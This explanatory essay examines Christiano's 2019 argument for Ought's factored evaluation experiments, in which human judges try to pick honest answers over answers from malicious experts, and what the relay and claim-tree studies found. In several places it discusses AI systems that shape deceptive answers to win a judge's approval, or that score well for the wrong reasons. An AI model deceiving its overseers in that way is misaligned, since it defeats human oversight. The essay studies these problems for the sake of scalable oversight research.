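# Paul Christiano's 2019 case for Ought's factored cognition experiments, and what the experiments found

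## What Christiano argued in July 2019

Ought was a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco that studied how to delegate difficult thinking, first to people and later to machines, when the delegator cannot check the result. Its main subject was factored cognition, which it described in 2018 as answering hard questions by breaking the thinking into small pieces for people who "don't know the big picture". Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want of them. He also donated to Ought and sat on its board. In July 2019 he published *Ought: why it matters and ways to help*, a post that described the experiments Ought was running with human participants and explained why he thought their outcome mattered.

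Factored cognition has two main forms, and Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates both with a toy question about listing the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation, participants produce the list by handing parts of the job to one another. In factored evaluation, experts have already proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and participants divide up the work of deciding which is better. Ought had switched from generation to evaluation in March 2019, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

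Christiano's post is about factored evaluation. He described a principal who wants to reward experts for good work on a hard problem but cannot tell good work from bad. He asked whether the principal can split the evaluation into smaller pieces, delegate those to other experts, and reward good work on the pieces by the same method. He did not say that these experiments would settle the wider question of whether people can solve hard tasks in general by decomposing them.

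### Iterated amplification and its relatives

Much of the reason for running the experiments comes from iterated amplification, a proposal Christiano doesn't mention in the post. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A machine-learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. For a task such as designing a transit system, no program can compute that signal, and no single person can judge the result well. They proposed building the signal from smaller judgments that a person can make.

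Call the human H and the model X. One round goes as follows:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help. X answers it. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer A to the original question.
2. A second model learns from records of these sessions to imitate H's part, both the choice of subquestions and the final answer, because human time is expensive.
3. The imitator and X together answer many more questions, which yields a large set of pairs (Q, A).
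4. X learns from these pairs to give the answer A directly, without the subquestions.

The four processes run in parallel and repeat. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions H could have answered alone, and X learns those simple answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, which X learns to answer in turn. After training, nobody needs the tree of subquestions, and X may reach its answers in a quite different way. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the assumptions that a person can identify the smaller components of a task and can do very small instances of it unaided.

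The 2018 experiments left both assumptions untested. Christiano and colleagues used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network, and a hand-written program took the place of the human. The method worked on these tasks with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that program per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples. But they said the results shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, a question that experiments with human participants could help answer.

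The experiments in the same paper trained X to copy the answers of the human-and-model team, but the authors suspected that in many important applications they would instead learn a reward function from the team and train X to maximise it. A reward function has to rank answers, which is what the judge does in factored evaluation. Ought made this connection explicitly, explaining that a demonstration gives a model an example of good work, but a model that cannot copy it exactly also needs feedback on which of its imperfect attempts is better.

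Christiano called the ideal towards which amplification tends HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano thought HCH was the best way then known to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

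Nobody knows how capable such a hierarchy would be. A commenter asked about a version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can put ten questions to the level below, for a total of about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that it could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity if people could also pass around references to large objects, but said most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. The central doubt about factored cognition is that some kinds of understanding may form only when one person thinks about a subject for a long time, which the hierarchy doesn't allow.

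In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested a related method, debate, which trains two AI systems to argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who sees the whole exchange and picks a winner. This depends on their claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They considered debate and amplification nearly equivalent, at least in theory, because both explore a tree of arguments too large for any human to read. Factored evaluation combines debate's opposed experts with amplification's recursive delegation.

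### The experiment he described

Ought recruits judges, honest experts and malicious experts. A judge gets a question that is too hard to answer unaided. In the early experiments, the question is hard because it concerns a long article and the judge may read only a few hundred characters of it. The honest expert has read the article and gives a good answer, and the malicious expert gives a bad one. If the answers are too long to read, the judge receives a compact version of each and inspects parts of it as needed.

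To choose between the experts' answers, the judge asks subquestions. The honest expert answers each as well as possible, and the malicious expert may offer a competing bad answer. Each disputed subquestion becomes a new experiment of the same form, where a judge must choose between the two subanswers and may ask further subquestions. The malicious expert wins if judges accept bad subanswers that lead to a bad answer to the original question.

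Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, worked through an example in a June 2019 talk. It used an article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge has to say whether the plan could have worked. One answer is that it had fundamental problems, and the other is that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to someone who has not read the article.

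So the judge asks for the best argument bearing on the choice, and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* showed that a boat made of pykrete is possible, which favours the second answer. One expert calls the argument strong, and the other says it is refuted by the claim that the presenters doubted the method would work at full size. This leaves two smaller questions: whether the claim would defeat the argument if true, and whether it is true. On whether it is true, the experts quote different parts of the article. One quotation is about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other reports that the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. A judge who has read nothing else can see which quotation answers the question. Both results are then used in the original comparison. The claim is true and defeats the argument from the small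 boat, so the case for the second answer loses its main support.

### Why the top answer might be right

The argument for the scheme is inductive. At the bottom of the tree are questions that a judge can settle by reading a short passage. If judges get these right, and if a judge who has correct answers to the subquestions of any higher question picks the better of its two proposed answers, then judges also get the questions one level up right. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the top, so no judge needs to understand the whole. Stuhlmüller described the same process in terms of rewards, saying that good incentives for easy questions make possible good incentives for slightly harder ones, and so on up to questions that no one could evaluate directly.

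The argument depends heavily on the second supposition. The judge has to think of subquestions whose answers settle the original question, and the questions have to keep getting smaller, or the process never ends. Christiano acknowledged a version of this last problem for HCH, telling a commenter that if the chain of questions has no end, the definition no longer determines a single outcome, and bad outcomes have to be ruled out separately.

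One wrong subanswer can be enough to make the final answer wrong. Suppose that, in the Habakkuk case, a judge wrongly accepts that the presenters' doubts about size have no bearing on what naval engineers could have done. The small boat then counts as good evidence, and the top judge chooses the wrong answer despite reasoning correctly from the subanswers. In a tree where every question has three subquestions and there are three levels below the top, there are forty judgments. If each judgment is wrong 2 per cent of the time, independently, and the top answer needs all of them to be right, it will be right only about 45 per cent of the time. With one error in a thousand, the figure is 96 per cent. The odds can be better in a real tree, since a careful judge can approach the same fact from two directions. But they can also be worse, because a malicious expert will look for the one branch where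 judges are weakest, and a low average error rate doesn't prevent that.

In this respect, the experiment is a stricter test than amplification requires. Christiano and colleagues asked only that a human coordinating several copies of a model do better than one copy alone; a 10 per cent improvement from ten copies would still give the model something to learn from. This was enough because they assumed that every copy is trained only to solve the problem it receives. Ought's malicious expert represents the case where that assumption fails and an answer has been shaped to win approval. Decomposition might therefore still help honest workers even if judges lost the game.

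### His reasons for caring about the result

Christiano's argument about alignment starts from the premise that training adjusts a system to score well on a measurable objective. In the best case, he wrote, the resulting system behaves like an expert with an incentive to optimise that objective. Such an expert may know a great deal that its overseers do not, and will reveal it only if doing so improves its score. Designing an objective that rewards sharing this knowledge seemed to him a critical step in alignment, and factored evaluation is a candidate for that objective.

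Beyond this analogy, Christiano said factored evaluation was a major component of his best guess about how to align AI. Carrying out that guess might literally mean training AI systems to take the human participants' places. Ought also planned for models to eventually produce the subquestions, the expert answers and the judgments. On this view, the experiments were an early trial of a training procedure, run with human participants while mistakes would do little harm.

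Christiano also gave a reason that did not depend on his ideas about alignment being right. He argued that work is easier to delegate when feedback comes quickly. For example, it is easier to get someone to run a conference that attendees rate highly than one that helps them work out how to get what they actually want. He was more confident that this problem is real than that the current understanding of alignment was correct. He expected progress on it to favour AI that helps people cope with long-term challenges over AI that designs new technologies or manipulates people. Even apart from AI, he thought society would gain from knowing how to delegate hard, open-ended problems and that a modest group of people should work on it, though it would not have been his highest priority without the connection to AI.

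### How far human experts resemble trained models

Christiano wanted researchers to use the comparison between human experts and powerful AI systems as much as they could, but he made one large exception. He said the comparison holds when "ignoring misaligned learned optimization", the possibility that training produces a system whose own aims merely happened to score well. Factored evaluation can improve the training objective, but it offers little protection against this problem because a system can do well on a good objective for the wrong reasons.

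Even within that limit, the experiments reproduced only part of the situation. The experts did know more than the judge, but Ought mostly used instructions in place of incentives. Stuhlmüller said Ought told one expert to be as accurate and honest as possible and the other to trick the judge. Asked whether the honest expert received a reward, he said that for the moment Ought relied on participants to do the right thing. The experiments could therefore show whether judges pick out an honest answer when they are given one. It takes a further inference to conclude that a self-interested expert would then choose to be honest, though the inference is a fair one if honest answers reliably win.

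Differences in skill make both success and failure harder to interpret. A contractor inventing a plausible lie about a magazine article is a far weaker opponent than a model that has practised against judges many thousands of times, so success against contractors would not guarantee success against such a model. Irving and colleagues made a related point, that debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength because a much stronger liar may tell lies that the other side cannot refute. People also misread questions and vary in ability, so a failed experiment might reflect carelessness more than a flaw in the method.

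Christiano said that the reading limit is the least lifelike part of the design. He called it an artificial restriction and a warm-up for cases in which experts know things that they could not explain to a judge in any reasonable time. Debaters can settle a dispute about an article by quoting it, but an experienced engineer who senses that a design will fail may have no passage to quote. Irving and colleagues raised the same difficulty about arguments that depend on concepts the judge lacks, and concluded that whether humans are good enough judges is an empirical question. They hoped to learn a great deal from debates between people in which the experts had more time, information or expertise than the judge, which is close to what Ought went on to do.

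### What he expected, and what he had at stake

Christiano wrote that he would like factored evaluation experiments to be "working well at scale" before AI systems were powerful enough to take part in them, but he gave no error rate or number of participants that would count as working well. He did expect to learn enough along the way to revise the scheme substantially or reject it altogether, which would leave fewer trials for later, when there would be less room for error. A clear failure would have met that expectation almost as well as a success, while inconclusive experiments would have met neither the expectation nor his hope for the experiments. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he similarly said that even if amplification was not the answer to AI safety, it probably shared subproblems with work that would matter later.

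Stuhlmüller said in June 2019 that Ought had taken roughly six months to arrive at its current design. Over the next year or so, he hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence" on whether the scheme could work for limited sets of questions. Ought (2018) had reported about 100 participant-hours of experiments in the second half of 2018 and called the work exploratory, meaning that it was not designed to give substantial evidence either way.

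The post also appealed for help. Christiano thought Ought was probably the best current opportunity to turn an additional dollar into more AI safety. It was the main safety project he donated to, and he disclosed both his donations and his seat on its board. As a board member, he saw more of Ought than an outside donor would, but he was also more likely to think well of it. Ought was spending around $1 million a year. Christiano was happy with how it had handled its exploratory stages but only "tentatively excited" about its execution.

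Christiano also estimated the value of working for Ought as an experiment participant, which paid $25 an hour. He roughly guessed that an hour from a very competent contractor who shared Ought's aims did as much good as a donation of $25 to $50, on top of the wage. Ought wanted 5 to 20 hours a week, which would be equivalent to donating between $125 and $1,000 weekly. So many people applied that Ought soon took the advertisement down for lack of capacity. It kept looking for a senior web developer to rebuild Mosaic, the software that ran the experiments.

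### An objection from economics

One reader of the post asked why this was new, since nearly every institution has to get experts to reveal what they know, and a large literature, including experiments, should already exist. Christiano replied that economists have studied such problems at length, but usually assume that someone can eventually discover the truth or observe how a decision turned out, even if only partly or at a cost, as when a firm looks at its profits. He knew of no economic work on cases with no external truth to check against, except negative results that economists use to justify adding other assumptions. He was less sure that economists had nothing useful to say about the easier case, in which checking is possible but expensive and some experts are malicious.

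Christiano argued that existing institutions practically always rely on at least one of three things: trusted experts or a principal who understands the field, a trusted person who can follow an expert's reasoning once it is explained, or the ability to monitor outcomes and see what works. He could not think of any institutions that do well with none of these. He thought this arrangement works acceptably today but would break down quickly with powerful AI, whose reasoning might be too long for anyone to follow and whose results might arrive too late.

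Factored evaluation would divide an expert's argument among many people, who might each follow a piece of it even though no single trusted person could follow the whole. The negative results Christiano briefly mentioned deserve more weight than he gave them, since they would seem to threaten a scheme that rewards experts without having access to the truth. The available answer is that factored evaluation does have some access, because a judge at the bottom of the tree can read the passage in question. The experiments had to test how much of the truth about a hard problem can be reduced to checks at that level.

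## The relay programming experiment of 2018 and the dispute over it

Before Ought turned to factored evaluation, it tried dividing up the work of producing answers. From September to November 2018, it had volunteers write programs in relay. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 amplification paper, who thought Christiano's writing on amplification would make a good game. Ben Goldhaber built the software and ran the sessions for Ought.

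The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both insight and a working program. One puzzle is to find how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player saw only the puzzle. Later players also had a shared document of notes and an editor with the code so far, and the relay ended when someone's program produced the answer the website accepts. Goldhaber and Owain Evans, who wrote up the experiment, thought that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. They expected the relay to be substantially slower, since reading a hard puzzle could take up a whole turn. Such a player could help only by doing a small job an earlier player had set out.

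### Four problems out of forty

Ought gave a first account in December 2018, and Goldhaber and Evans published the full one in July 2020 with slightly higher totals. They counted 103 programmers, who started 40 problems and spent 48 hours on them. Chains of more than five people formed on 25 of the problems, and players solved four.

Some of the chains worked as intended. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, three players in quick succession built on one another's work and reached the correct answer. On another puzzle, players came within about a hundred-millionth of the right number after thirteen turns, but the puzzle still counted as unsolved.

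The longest chain, of 41 players, worked on Pandigital Step Numbers, a puzzle that asks for a count of very large numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program used true-or-false flags to record which digits a number had used, and one line wrongly set the flag for the first digit to false. The players made substantial progress, but the faulty line was still there when the last one finished. Goldhaber and Evans thought the faulty line had probably contributed to the failure, because the program had become too large for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes.

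One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Sometimes reading it took the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Factored cognition depends on dividing work this way, and players had to work out the divisions as they went along.

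The success rate of one in ten partly reflects how little time the players had. The 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes for each of the 40 problems, roughly the length of one solo attempt, and players spent much of that catching up. Some problems got far less than the average. By Ought's December count, 15 received four turns or fewer, which is at most 40 minutes, and a single programmer would also have left many of these unsolved in that time. The 41-player chain is better evidence of a real difficulty, because its players spent nearly seven hours on a problem that should have taken one person at most an hour and a half.

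The experiment also had no comparison group of people solving the same puzzles alone. Ought acknowledged in December 2018 that some players could not have solved them even without the relay, which made it hard to attribute failures to decomposition. It also found that players usually needed several turns to learn to set up the work for the next player instead of pushing ahead themselves, and most had few turns. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" than ordinary work on problems of this kind. Goldhaber later said the experiment had not been particularly informative about the wider question, since the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software might have caused the results.

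### Its distance from the experiment Christiano promoted

The relay ended eight months before Christiano's July 2019 post and differed from the experiments he described there in almost every way that mattered to his argument. Ought classified its work up to the end of 2018 as factored generation. The relay had no judges or malicious experts, and Project Euler could check any final answer immediately, which removed the difficulty Christiano wanted to study.

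The relay also gave every player the original puzzle and everything earlier players had left, rather than a separate subquestion, and only the time limit made them divide the work. Ought chose not to impose a tree-shaped decomposition because it wanted to see what strategies people would find. Goldhaber and Evans accepted that their results would matter less if such decomposition turned out to be important.

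Ought was running small tree-shaped experiments at the same time, using its Mosaic software. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. In most sessions, participants had about 90 seconds for each piece of a question. The groups finished only a few questions. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long, so the relay was not the only experiment with high overhead. Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and doubted that the sessions had reached the hardest part of the problem.

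### Wentworth's argument from companies

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that nobody had needed an experiment to find this out. He described the piece as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were less harsh. He claimed that anyone who has done skilled office work at a company of more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at splitting up cognitive problems. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say that everyone in it would be trying to help, but Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are also trying to help. He thought bureaucracies work badly because coordination and good ways of dividing work between people are scarce.

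Wentworth gave the example of a contract where only the business owner knows what the deal should achieve and only the lawyer knows the law. He expected the two together to produce a worse contract than an owner who was also an expert in contract law. He argued that people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution. He also thought that factored cognition could help to align AI only if the large majority of real-world problems can be broken up, so a steady supply of counterexamples would be enough to rule it out.

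In the discussion that followed, an engineer made the complaint in more detail. The engineer argued that a team of ten can design a better device than any one of its members, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with largely overlapping knowledge. A fault in a laser may be easiest to fix by changing an algorithm, and someone has to know about both to see this. The engineer expected a project to collapse if a hundred people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. This objection challenges factored cognition more directly than complaints about office politics do, because it would apply even to perfectly cooperative workers.

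Wentworth presented the relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. He said this basically matched the published results. Those results do include messy notes and slow starts, but in Prize Strings the players built on each other's work. Wentworth also remembered turns of about five minutes, though he was unsure. They lasted ten.

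He recalled hearing from Christiano in the summer of 2019 about a forthcoming Ought experiment and being certain that it would fail. But the relay had finished in November 2018, and Ought was working on factored evaluation by the following summer, so the relay's results cannot confirm his forecast.

### Shah's forecast and his reasons for hope

Shlegeris's proposal included a puzzle about rearranging the digits of cube numbers, which he was 75 per cent confident he could solve alone in five hours. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher known for the *Alignment Newsletter*, predicted in response that a relay would take more than 50 times as long, or over 250 hours of work by 1,500 people. He suspected that a relay would never solve the puzzle unless one player happened to be able to do so within ten minutes. He thought a 45-minute problem much more feasible, but found it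 plausible that the fifth player would ignore the earlier work and find the answer, much as Wentworth's informant described.

Shah reposted this forecast in 2022 to show that people who were hopeful about factored cognition had anticipated the relay's results, and Wentworth congratulated him. Shah had predicted well how the relay would go wrong, but his estimate of a fiftyfold slowdown was for a much harder problem than the ones Ought used, and he was unsure how large the slowdown would be on easier ones. His forecast shows that someone could expect the relay to go badly and still have hope for AI, which weakens Wentworth's suggestion that such hope came from inexperience.

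That hope rested on differences between a human bureaucracy and a system built from copies of one AI model. The most practical difference is in preparation. A human organisation has to teach its procedures to each new member, so the work of training grows with the number of people. If every worker is a copy of one model, developers only have to train it once, and can use far more elaborate procedures. Shah suspected that relay players would have done much better with a procedure agreed in advance, though he was not very confident of this. Wentworth accepted the general point, but replied that if so much depends on preparation, it should be central to proposals for AI, and researchers should make testing it on humans a high priority. Shah's argument is stronger, because most relay players were strangers with little practice, and their failures are weak evidence of what a trained team could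 do.

Shah also argued that people in typical bureaucracies do not share the bureaucracy's goals. Wentworth asked why imitations of humans would be any different. Shah answered that he was imagining a model trained to do a particular task, without a human's other wants, and that even copies with human wants would have less politics because they would be identical. He admitted that this leaves open how to train such a model, which he considered the hard part, so his answer assumes that a large part of the alignment problem has been solved.

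Wentworth's position is stronger on the question of size. Shah pointed out that if each worker can ask other workers two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification would approximate an organisation of 2^100 workers, far larger than anything humans have built. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by supposing that things change at enormous scale. Shah agreed that scale is a reason for optimism only if larger groups do at least slightly better than smaller ones, which his other arguments would have to show.

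### Shared interests and free labour

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about alignment and is also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth had generalised too quickly from human institutions to artificial ones. Economists explain many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets by people's differing interests. Dai argued that most of those inefficiencies would disappear from the theory if everyone wanted the same thing. Human labour is also expensive, while HCH has an unlimited supply of labour. He asked why shared aims and unlimited free labour would still not be enough.

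Wentworth replied that he had seen plenty of coordination problems even at start-ups of about 20 people, where almost everyone was working towards the same end. He thought the main difficulty was information, such as working out which part of a project had caused a success or failure. Another participant in the discussion agreed, giving the example of a shared house during the Covid-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to report their exposure honestly, but they had no easy way to tell each other how their actions affected the household. They spent hours each week negotiating rules until they agreed to charge each person for the risk they took.

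The relay offers some support for Wentworth's point about shared interests. Its volunteers were trying to solve the same puzzle and had little to gain from misleading one another, yet they struggled with unreadable notes and hidden bugs. The relay does less to weaken Dai's point about labour, because with 72 minutes per problem, Ought could not discover what would happen if other workers had unlimited time to check each line and rewrite the notes. Wentworth also gave this point some weight, but he doubted that companies would hire so few coordinators if adding more kept helping.

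Wentworth also described a danger that free labour might make worse. Someone deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next person may pass it up. A larger tree would produce more such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top whether or not they were true, even if everyone involved meant well. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem but knew of no good real-world evidence that it was enough to make teams useless. The relay experiment, with a chain of 41 programmers, was far too small to settle the question.

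### What failure among humans can show

Amplification needs only a team that does better than one of its members, though much of the dispute compares a group with one person who has unlimited time. In the relay, a chain of players would have to do better than one player with ten minutes, and Prize Strings suggests that this sometimes happens. Wentworth expected a small team of copies of himself to do far better than he would alone, though he thought they would manage this mainly by not using very many copies. A gain like this is enough for a first round of amplification, but it does not show that the gains continue through a hundred rounds. Inefficiency still matters, because developers will have little reason to use a decomposed system if an ordinary one gives better answers at a fraction of the cost.

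In a separate discussion of factored cognition, Shah said that Ought had tended to choose tests whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than tests whose failure would show that the idea could not work. He gave the example of people solving the hardest exercise in a textbook they have not read. He did not expect a small group to do this without further tricks, and did not think Ought expected it either. Ought had talked from early on about using automation to make much larger trees possible.

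This is a reasonable defence of the idea against the relay's poor results, but it is harder to reconcile with Christiano's expectation that experiments with human participants would teach researchers enough to revise the scheme or reject it. If a small group's failure can always be attributed to its size, such experiments can give good reason to continue but hardly ever good reason to stop. Wentworth's evidence from companies doesn't provide a good reason to stop either, since companies are not made of identical, trained copies, but in light of it supporters need to say what result with human participants would change their minds.

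## The factored evaluation experiments of 2019 and 2020

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, which it had used in the relay and the Mosaic sessions, to factored evaluation. That October it gave four reasons for the change. If experts can already answer a question well, it makes sense to use their answers instead of rebuilding the same ability out of small pieces. The same applies to machine-learning systems, as long as someone can judge their output. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

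The third reason was that, in Ought's own experiments, answering any interesting question took extremely large trees of work. Ought considered letting an expert answer for a whole branch at once while an adversary chose which branches to expand, looking for a place where decomposition fails. This approach is already close to factored evaluation. The last reason was that training also needs a way to rank a model's imperfect attempts.

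The change also weakens Wentworth's later objection, which was based on companies. One person who understands both the business and the law can draft the whole contract, and only the checking has to be split. But a judge who sees one clause at a time may still miss a fault caused by how two clauses interact.

### The question game

Ought's first factored evaluation experiments were games that closely matched Christiano's description. A typical question asked what the author of a Pitchfork album review thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and ask up to six questions before choosing between the honest expert's answer and the malicious expert's. Each of those questions went to a different judge, who followed the same rules, and each line of questioning ended when a judge chose without asking anything. Experts could make misleading arguments,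 but they were not allowed to lie about what a quotation said or where in the text it came from.

More than 60 people took part, and Ought put their combined work at over 150 hours a week. That weekly total was higher than the total for the whole second half of 2018, though it averaged only about two and a half hours per person. Rohin Shah explained in the *Alignment Newsletter* that the malicious experts received many advantages that the honest ones lacked. These advantages were meant to compensate for the fact that people may not find the best possible lies. They partly address the worry that a contractor is a much weaker opponent than a highly trained model.

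Ought wanted to show that judges consistently choose the honest answer, even against a very strong malicious expert. In October 2019 it wrote that it had not yet shown the method "works reliably" on these reading questions. It published no overall success rate, so readers could not tell whether the judges were nearly reliable or close to guessing. Shah's newsletter called the work distinct progress but too exploratory to support any big conclusions.

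The game disappointed Ought, which had expected players to develop good questioning strategies if they had clear rules and feedback. Players did develop some interesting tactics, but many were tailored to Pitchfork reviews or to quirks of the rules, and Ought wanted strategies that would work on open-ended questions in general. Its own staff also found such strategies hard to develop. Ought concluded that it needed a few people to give the problem sustained attention, preferably people with a background in probability and logic.

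It listed four promising candidates:

- Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, splits each answer into separate claims and asks the experts for evidence on each.
- Malicious Credences, by Liam Donovan, asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it are likely to mislead.
- A strategy by Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, always starts by asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide, and then follows it.
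- Factored Justification, by Saunders, and a similar idea by Mati Roy ask for a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, and then check the two arguments.

Ought considered none of these strategies sufficient alone. Christiano and Saunders's strategy, for example, makes the choice of subquestions another question for the experts, but the judge must then recognise a good procedure when the malicious expert is offering a bad one.

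### Careless mistakes and growing trees

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage, and the malicious expert could then win without telling a convincing lie. Ought's remedy was ensembling, or giving the same small task to several people and combining their judgments, for example by a vote. If each judge makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only about 3 per cent of the time. The gain depends on that independence. A lie that would fool most people will also fool most of the voters, so ensembling protects better against carelessness than against a clever opponent. Using three judges also triples the number of judgments, and the trees were already too large.

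If every judge asks all six questions, a tree with three levels below the original question needs 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 judging tasks, plus the work of writing two answers to every question. Actual trees were smaller but still hard to finish. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and the judge at the top had still not chosen an answer. That tree had about a sixth as many questions as the full three-level one. Participants completed only about three assignments a day, so waiting for the next person probably caused most of the delay. Ought had given up factored generation partly because of the size of its trees, and it now had the same problem with evaluation.

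Ought could not tell from an unfinished tree whether a strategy leads to the right answer. It therefore introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path to explore and yield to each other's answers everywhere else. Three levels then need four judging tasks instead of 259. Shah pointed out the resemblance to debate, which also follows one branch of a much larger tree. Exploring a single path makes the choice of branch very important, because an honest expert who contests the wrong point may lose even if every judge on the path reasons well. A finished game also tests the judges only on that path.

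### Claim trees about film reviews

Ought then decided to have its staff design the strategies and test them in smaller parts, starting with single-layer trees. The main result was *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), in which Saunders and colleagues at Ought tested arguments laid out in advance, much as Factored Justification proposes.

An expert on Ought's staff read a film review from a collection that Ought attributed to the critic Roger Ebert. The expert wrote a claim about it that the expert thought was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a claim tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine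 each step.

Each judge saw one step without the others. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. These tasks correspond to the two suppositions in the inductive argument for factored evaluation.

Judges in the test could not ask questions, which are an important part of the game. They had to use the subclaims and quotations that the experts had chosen beforehand, and rebuttals could contain only quotations, with no explanation of why they mattered. The experiment could therefore show whether people can check the pieces of a finished argument, but not whether they can think of the right questions to ask about an argument that is still unfinished.

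At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. A low percentile gives more weight to the sceptics. For example, the 25th percentile of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent is 17.5 per cent. A step passed if the combined estimate was above a chosen threshold, and Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

### Results by depth

Ought built 51 trees and analyzed the 49 that had enough judgments, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments on three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the trees also had subclaims and averaged 4.2 steps.

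The depth-0 version tested whether people could guess the answers without evidence, and they could not. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When they had to pick true or false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right.

Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, because accepting a false claim is more dangerous than rejecting a true one. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall, the share of true claims accepted, while keeping precision above 80 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all claims classified correctly.

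| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures are weak evidence that judges improve as the trees get deeper, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data and measured performance on the same data. This can make judges look more accurate than they are. At depth 0, for example, judges had no evidence to work from, yet their precision is perfect because the chosen settings accept only two claims, both of which happen to be true.

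The depth-2 results are much worse with other settings. Accuracy falls to 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, and to 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75 per cent. A rule that called every claim false would score 0.51. A setting close to the best one, the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29 per cent, still gives 0.67, but Ought found few settings with both high precision and high accuracy. The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments is practically the lowest one, so under the best setting a single very sceptical judge can cause a true claim to be judged false. Some steps had more judges than others, and each extra judge makes a very low estimate more likely.

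The difference between depths 1 and 2 is smaller still. Both versions accepted 11 claims, and precision rose from 0.82 to 0.91 because one of those claims was false instead of two. The counts also total 51 trees at depths 0 and 1 but 49 at depth 2, so the sets are not exactly the same. Judges of the main claim could see up to 600 characters at depth 2 and 400 at depth 1, although some of the extra text was standard wording. Ought said that its results did not show whether the two depths differed significantly. This matters because Christiano's idea depends on extra layers letting judges settle questions they could not settle with one.

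There is better evidence for Ought's modest conclusion that judges who see one step at a time can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones. Nine trees with false claims had a step whose 25th-percentile judgment was below 25 per cent, compared with only one tree with a true claim. If both kinds of tree had been equally likely to contain such a step, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because this analysis was also exploratory.

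Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional errors, but judges' estimates for the same step varied widely. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps the average estimate was above 50 per cent even when the expert thought the claim false. This helps explain why the best setting relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge.

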